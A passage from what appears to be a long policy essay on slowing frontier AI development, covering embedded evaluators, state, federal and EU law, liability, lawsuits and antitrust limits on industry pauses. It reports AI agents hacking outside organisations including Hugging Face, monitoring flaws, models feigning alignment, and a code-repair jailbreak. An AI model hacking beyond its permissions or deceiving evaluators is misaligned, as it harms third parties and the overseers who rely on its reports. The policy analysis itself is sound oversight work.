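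Evaluators' need for future access is a bigger worry than friendship. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face incident, but they acknowledged that they had made judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it that were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. If unpaid and openly critical evaluators feel this pressure, firms that depend on developers for income will probably feel it more.

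Accenture has such a dependence, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. In their September open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, the evaluators argued against evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. In a well-known case from financial auditing, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

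An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of what helps. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some of the factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results don't show how much central payment alone achieved. A government could apply the same measures to AI by charging developers a fee, using it to pay evaluators assigned at random, and rechecking some of their results.

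### Are there enough of them?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. JPMorgan's 65 examiners missed a huge loss, which supports his view, though a bank has many more branches and products than an AI company.

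Qualified evaluators may be harder to find than money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but few researchers can tell whether a model is pretending to be aligned, and AI companies compete to hire them. The companies may also try to buy the evaluators. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Evaluation methods are also young, and Krywko warned in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods are.

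Six people can still do useful work if they choose a few important claims and test them without warning. Two researchers found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. But if such a small team reports no problems, that should reassure the public only about the claims the team tested.

### Secrecy and comparison

If evaluators cannot compare companies, a developer cannot learn from their reports whether its rivals are keeping to the same rules. The current arrangements make comparison difficult. Companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. At OpenAI, each assessor studies a different question. When METR assessed several developers' internal agents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it avoided inviting comparisons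 between the developers.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a leaked training method could speed up every rival. Evaluators can reduce this risk with better security. METR (2026) lets its researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and restricts most of its services to approved devices. To compare companies without exposing their methods, evaluators could answer the same short list of questions at each one, such as whether the company completed each waiting period and how many exceptions it made. A regulator could receive the full reports and publish only the comparison. Transluce has taken a small step toward this by agreeing to document its working conditions according to a common standard.

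### Watching without the power to stop

An evaluator who finds that a company is about to break its promise cannot stop the training run. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, and then to the safety committee of the foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full findings. That committee can stop a release, but the foundation and the company share most of their directors. At Anthropic, METR can go to the public, but writing a report may take weeks, and the run could be over by then.

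Even supervisors with legal powers can be slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

Supporters of embedded evaluators can reply that observation is useful even if the evaluators can't stop anything. Credible reports could be enough in an assurance game, where each company would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. Customers, investors, courts and lawmakers could also act on public findings. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race anyway, which is a reason to pair evaluators with a regulator that could block a model, such as the one in Amodei's proposed law. To be useful to that regulator, evaluators would need to report a suspected violation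 within days, without waiting for the company to approve the wording.

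## Legal duties, government powers and liability

Evaluators can reveal that a company has broken a promise, but only a regulator or a court can fine the company or force it to withdraw its model or compensate the people it has harmed. Fines make it more expensive to rush development. An order to withhold a model stops the work it covers until the developer meets a condition. Liability lets the developer choose its own pace, provided it can pay for the damage.

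### Duties to publish and report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to disclose their practices. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

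Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic endorsed the law, but thezvi noted that the company wrote a separate framework to comply with it, alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, complained that the new document contains no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

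The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban, cut the fines and brought the act close to SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

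| Law | Who has the main duties | Highest fine | Can officials withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

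For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes' sales, while the European fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. Even that would not deter a company that stood to gain $2 billion by finishing early, but the power to take its model off the European market might.

The European Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026. The EU's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Its duties concern models that companies put on the European market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face included unreleased models.

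On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under older laws for creating a public nuisance and for unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. These claims can cover conduct during testing even if nobody was hurt, unlike SB 53's category for loss of control. The unfair practices law allows the state to seek only $2,500 per violation, but a court can also order a company to change its practices.

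### The power to block a model

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, explained that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws first because, while the risks were still unclear, detailed rules could have created pointless paperwork for companies and missed the real dangers. Amodei now considered the risks clear enough to regulate AI somewhat like aircraft, with compulsory tests and an agency that could block or reverse a release.

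The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The revenue and spending tests partly address the complaint that 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the frontier, since a small company could pass that level and still be exempt.

Developers would publish a risk report every six months and certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue. The framework leaves open how governments should block dangerous models, but under its main option an agency could act on four grounds:

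- The developer has not published the required reports or completed the required evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

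Anthropic also suggested ways to stop an agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The second restriction would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it could also leave the agency unable to act when its scientists found a danger that a qualified evaluator had missed, because none of the four grounds would apply.

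The June proposal covered the release of models. In November Amodei extended it to training and internal use, which would let regulators slow work on the next model as well as sales of the current one. According to Hot Air, he suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The center could stop a model that lacked those safeguards without showing that the model posed an imminent danger.

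Members of Congress have written several bills, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both mentioned in *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal testing programme for advanced models. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

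### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On a Friday in June, the White House imposed export controls that shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to thezvi in *AI #173*. The government acted without a settled procedure, days after Anthropic had proposed its safeguards against government overreach. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, so a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to cut everyone off to comply.

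The administration said it acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Amazon had told officials about it, and they called Amodei. He tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, and the officials complained that he had not taken the matter seriously enough. They said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic sent staff to Washington, where they met officials the following Monday.

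According to thezvi, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix some code. The model would refuse to hack a server, but it would find and repair flaws in a program, and an attacker could learn from the repairs how to break into unrepaired copies. thezvi thought Anthropic could not fix this without taking away much of the model's ability to write code. He added that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were still available, had easily found the same flaws. This is a critic's account, and officials may have worried about what Fable could do beyond the demonstration.

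On the seventh day of the suspension, he put the chance that it would end by 1 July at a little under 50%. Anthropic was releasing frontier models again by November, when it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

The government showed that it could stop a model within hours, which would be valuable in a real emergency. But Anthropic had no agreed test to pass and no way of knowing how long the stop would last. Under Anthropic's own June proposal, the agency would have had to prove one of the listed violations and treat equally capable models alike. That might have taken weeks, and a dangerous model could have stayed in use in the meantime. As a compromise, Anthropic's framework lets the agency act at once against imminent catastrophic risks, but its order lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

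The suspension is poor evidence that blocking releases slows research, because taking a model away from customers doesn't by itself stop its developer from training the next one.

### Federal law and the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025 Republicans proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported Amodei's objection that, without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. President Trump later signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

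Preemption affects the pace of AI development because it determines whether a state can require more caution than Congress does. Suppose a federal law required a 60-day waiting period and New York passed a law requiring 90. If the federal rule is a floor, companies under New York's law wait 90 days. If it is a ceiling, they wait 60, and New York cannot respond to a new danger until Congress acts.

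In June Anthropic opposed federal preemption of state law unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and even then it wanted preemption limited to the specific functions the federal law covered. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that leaked in the autumn, appeared to preempt more than this. Calvin said the draft would override significant parts of state law, seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models, and set an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block one. He acknowledged that it also contained good provisions. thezvi judged the draft stronger than a rival bill, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

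In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and pointed out that the company had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version. In his November essay, he returned to something like the June position, that federal law should primarily be a floor and states should be free to go further in most areas.

The strongest argument for preemption is that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. The expense is a problem for a start-up that sells a chatbot, but it is a weak reason to protect the few frontier developers, which can afford to comply with several laws and could simply follow the strictest.

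### How liability puts a price on risk

Under negligence law, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays no matter how careful it was.

Suppose two more months of safety work would cost a company $300 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 1%. The work would reduce expected harm from $500 million to $100 million, a benefit to society of $400 million, which is more than the work would cost. Under strict liability the company would choose to wait, because waiting would cost it $400 million (the safety work plus the remaining expected damages), while releasing the model now would cost it $500 million in expected damages.

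Under negligence law, the company would make the same choice if a court would consider it careless not to wait. But the court would have to judge the risk years later, perhaps by asking what other developers did. If none had waited two months, the court might well find the early release reasonable. The company would then owe nothing for the accident and would save $300 million by not waiting.

The rules also affect whether a company builds the model at all. Under negligence, a careful company does not pay for the remaining $100 million in expected harm, which falls on the victims. It would therefore build a model that earned it $50 million after its other costs, even though the expected harm to the public was twice that amount. Under strict liability, it would not build the model, because it would have to pay for the harm. Strict liability therefore limits how much risky development takes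 place, as well as discouraging carelessness.

Amodei wants to keep a negligence standard, under which companies would pay in proportion to their fault when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Following the new safety rules would not protect them from a lawsuit. Athrappully (2026) reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that developers in California already cannot defend themselves by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove that the developer was at fault and that its model caused the harm.

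### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability for advanced AI, together with punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been much worse. The punitive damages would make companies pay for risking a catastrophe whose full damages they could never afford.

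If C is the expected cost of harm too large for anyone to compensate, and q is the chance that the same danger causes a smaller accident first, the punitive damages should be

D = C/q.

Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost is $100 million, which the company would otherwise mostly ignore. If the same fault has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first, a court should award $1 billion in damages after that accident. The company's expected payment is then 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, which matches the risk it created.

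This would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, because ordinary compensation for such minor damage would give OpenAI little reason to slow down.

The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million rather than $1 billion, but a jury could hardly tell that chance from one ten times as high. American law is another obstacle, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court also indicated that the Constitution rarely permits punitive awards ten or more times the victim's compensation. A $1 billion award for a hack that caused $1 million in harm would be a thousand times the compensation, though the court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened.

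Punishing near misses may also encourage companies to hide them. A law could borrow from aviation's reporting system by lowering the damages for a company that promptly reported an accident and sharply raising them for one that concealed it.

### Insurance and the limits of payment

Weil also favours compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would want to inspect a company's safeguards and charge more if they were weak. If developers could not release a model without cover, an insurer's refusal would delay the release without an official having to decide that the model was too dangerous.

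Nuclear power shows the limits of private insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor owners to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the owner's policy covers, all reactor owners must contribute. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the owners' liability at about that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage.

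AI developers could share losses in the same way, which would give each company a direct financial interest in its rivals' safety. But Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and others.

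A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost about $10 trillion if courts valued each life at $10 million. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, so selling the whole company at that price would cover only about 15% of the damages. The company's shareholders would not owe the rest, because they cannot lose more than they invested, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

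### Lawsuits that seek to stop development

On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco court to act before a catastrophe happens. According to Athrappully, they want the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable current one.

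The suit relies on the same California law against unfair business practices that Bonta used. The plaintiffs argue that it is unlawful to pursue recursive self-improvement, to develop superintelligence, or to release systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. Much of their evidence is what executives have said about the danger, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November.

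As private parties, the plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property, but California's supreme court has accepted that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff and resources to deal with a threat. They must also persuade a judge that building a more capable model is itself unlawful, although California's lawmakers have chosen to regulate it by requiring disclosure. Even if they won, the judge would need a way to tell whether one model is more capable than another, and developers have not agreed on how to measure this.

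States are asking for narrower orders. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sought to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. These orders are closer to pacing, because OpenAI could continue the work once it met their conditions. OpenAI announced a pause after Florida's filing, but its agents' misbehaviour that month gave it another reason to stop. Florida's motion was still pending two months later.

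Lawsuits are a slow and uneven way to set the pace of AI development. An order against five companies would not bind a sixth, and an order against OpenAI alone would help its rivals. Such lawsuits may also discourage candour, because lawyers will advise chief executives to say less if their warnings can become evidence against their companies.

### Rules before harm or payment after it

Some writers think existing liability is enough for now. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, would rely on courts to compensate victims, require developers to disclose their safety practices, and bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also stressed that developers face enormous liability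 for real-world damage, but said unsafe laboratories should be shut down.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than rules made in advance when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. Liability also costs little to run, because courts act only after an accident. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

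AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But developers could not pay for a catastrophe, and victims of a terrorist attack might never learn which model had helped the attacker. Liability is well suited to more limited harms, such as those caused by faulty software or bad medical advice, which courts can judge case by case. For the largest risks, it can only support rules made in advance. Amodei also wants both liability and such rules.

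Rules made in advance carry a greater risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the regulator to serve its interests. When Anthropic published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The leaked draft is a better reason for suspicion than the framework's compute threshold. A large company can gain from a law that keeps small rivals out, but also from one that looks strict, overrides tougher state laws and is nearly impossible to enforce. Lawmakers can guard against this by preserving states' powers, letting victims sue and choosing a standard for blocking models that an agency could realistically meet.

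### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced.

President Trump can still veto bills the new Congress passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. He has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom. In September he chose a voluntary accord with the leading companies instead. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its commitments.

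Regulation has some support in both parties. In September, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI developers (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The hardest issue to settle will probably be preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, because many companies want it most from a federal law and Bonta and other state officials have fought hardest to prevent it. A narrow law that gave an agency power to test and block frontier models, and overrode state laws only on those tests, might attract enough votes to pass Congress. But it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

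## Agreements between rival companies and competition law

Until Congress passes a law on pacing, frontier developers that want to slow down together will have to agree among themselves. They could sign a contract, give a shared auditor the power to call a pause, or adopt an industry standard. The agreement might limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, three options that the law firm Holland & Knight drew from Amodei's September plan. But these companies compete for the same customers, and American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

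### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that decides by itself to slow its AI development does not violate it.

Some agreements are illegal per se, or in themselves, and judges will not consider any justification for them. The Supreme Court treated price fixing this way in United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), and the category also includes rigging bids, dividing up markets and restricting output. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason. The modern version, from Ohio v. American Express (2018), has three steps. If customers challenged an agreed 60-day waiting period, it would work like this:

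1. The customers show that the wait harms competition, for example by delaying better models.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making their products more reliable.
3. The customers can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved this with less restraint.

The third step would be awkward for the companies. Customers would point out that each developer could test its models for 60 days without promising its rivals anything. The companies would have to reply that any developer that waited while the others carried on would fall too far behind, which amounts to blaming competition for the danger.

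### Why safety may be no excuse

A court could regard an agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly as a restriction of output, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less. Instead of paying more, as drivers do for petrol when oil output falls, subscribers would pay the same price for a worse model than competition would have given them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) treats NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984) as the main precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court called output limits ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because college sports cannot exist unless teams agree on some things. AI developers cannot make that argument, since they already build models without agreeing on a schedule.

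National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) is the case most damaging to a safety defence. The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from discussing prices with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and an industry could not overrule that decision by arguing that competition was unsafe.

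In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The US Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though the lawyers acted partly so that their clients would get a better defence.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees that these precedents settle the matter. He argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He relies on the ancillary restraints doctrine, under which courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. The argument is plausible if an accident would shut the whole industry down. However, a bare promise to slow down would not qualify, because the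 companies would need a real joint project, such as shared safety testing, and would have to show that it could not work without the delay.

Even a company that expected to win an antitrust suit might not risk one. Plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If a slowdown had cost subscribers $500 million, the companies would owe $1.5 billion, and a court could make any one of them pay the full amount. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

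### From the safest agreement to the riskiest

The legal risk rises as an agreement does more to slow development.

| What the companies agree to do | Example | Antitrust risk | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | One company explains how it stopped a model from cheating on tests | Low | None directly |
| Use common tests | Every company runs the same hacking test | Low, if each decides alone what to do about the result | Small |
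| Adopt common safeguards | Every company meets a minimum standard for protecting weights | Moderate | Some delay for companies below the standard |
| Adopt common thresholds | Nobody trains past a set score without agreed safeguards | High | Potentially large |
| Limit compute or set dates | Nobody starts a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP before July | Very high, and possibly illegal per se | Direct |

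In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, stated that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explained that the statement was about information such as attack signatures. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development or release dates.

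Companies that agree on common safeguards should remain free to exceed them, because setting a maximum carries more risk under competition law than setting a minimum. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former antitrust official, thinks an agreement not to deploy safety measures could amount to quality-fixing, in which competitors promise not to improve their products.

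Thresholds are harder to defend because one company's test result can stop another company's work. Felstead compared the versions of Alaga and Schuett's Coordinated Pausing scheme and saw little legal risk in purely voluntary pauses but significantly more in a formal agreement. The risk of using a shared auditor with a separate contract for each developer is between the two, but developers would still give up output because a rival failed a test.

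Two recent cases about hotel pricing software suggest that a court might ask whether such an auditor passes confidential data between rivals. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates through a shared vendor, relying on allegations that they gave it current, non-public data. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) contrasted this with a 2025 ruling in which a different appeals court sided with Las Vegas casinos in a similar case. An auditor that told every developer about a rival's unreleased model would be sharing this kind of data. Telling each developer only whether to stop would be safer, though developers could probably guess the reason.

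John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about building safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect. Better wording would help only if the procedures were real. As Felstead pointed out, the notification, checking and penalties that would make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement.

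### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement when they endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the reasoning in Professional Engineers.

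The plaintiffs do not object to a company choosing on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). American law generally protects joint lobbying, so the employees' July statement, which the plaintiffs cite as an early sign of coordination, is weak evidence for their claim.

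The subscribers' larger difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" contained no limit, date or promise, and the companies continued to release models. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. In a separate case this year, consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. A judge rejected those claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available.

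But public statements can still expose a company to legal action. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to describe how it would end a price war if its rival cooperated. Favaro and Clark's expectation that Anthropic would slow down if others verifiably did so is also conditional, though it concerned safety rather than prices and they wanted a public system of verification. A company can avoid this problem by announcing its own waiting period without conditions, as Anthropic did, and letting embedded evaluators report whether it complies. Rivals can then decide separately how to respond.

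### Legal routes to an agreement

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The existing routes suit joint research much better than a joint slowdown.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing pay only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this partial protection. The act generally does not cover promises to restrict a member's other research, so it would suit a shared alignment laboratory but not a limit on training runs.

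Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. During the COVID-19 pandemic the two agencies promised answers within seven days for some projects, so the process can be quick. A favourable letter makes a federal lawsuit unlikely, but it does not bind customers, states or judges.

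The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. If the president finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, which gives members a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not work, and officials supervise the meetings. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Reducing supply is a less natural use of the act. Using it to slow AI would also require a president who considered fast AI progress a threat, and Trump has called claims about AI's dangers a hoax.

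A new statutory exemption could authorise pacing directly. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials could promise not to sue, but only Congress could stop customers from suing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a narrow exemption that let companies exchange information about cyber threats, but not prices, customer lists or plans for future competition. A pacing exemption would have to be broader, because a company's date for training its next model is a plan for future competition.

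Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds. Developers would then be obeying the government rather than conspiring with each other. Amodei's proposed legislation would have this effect. A state could also require developers to wait, unless federal law prevented it, but merely approving a private agreement would not be enough. The Supreme Court protects such agreements only if a state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises how companies carry it out.

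### What officials have said

Federal officials have been much more sceptical of an antitrust exemption than of cooperation on safety. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He later called the combination "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division in October, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the two agencies under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption.

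The companies disagree about what they need. Altman and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that talks about safety could go ahead without a waiver. But in October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. These positions can both be right, since talks about safety need much less legal protection than limits on development.

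Written guidance would help. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had not replaced them by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One response to the inquiry suggested protecting research collaborations with up to 25% of a market, but that would do little for pacing, which works only if nearly every leading developer takes part.

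Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". Companies can still defend an agreement if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. The carmakers had cooperated legitimately on the technology before they limited its performance. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

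### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

Developers already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, supports safety research, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. This work belongs in the first two rows of the table. The Forum does not set limits on training or release.

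On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

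Each company made four commitments:

- Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems.
- Give an internal team responsibility for checking that these controls work and fixing any problems.
- Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
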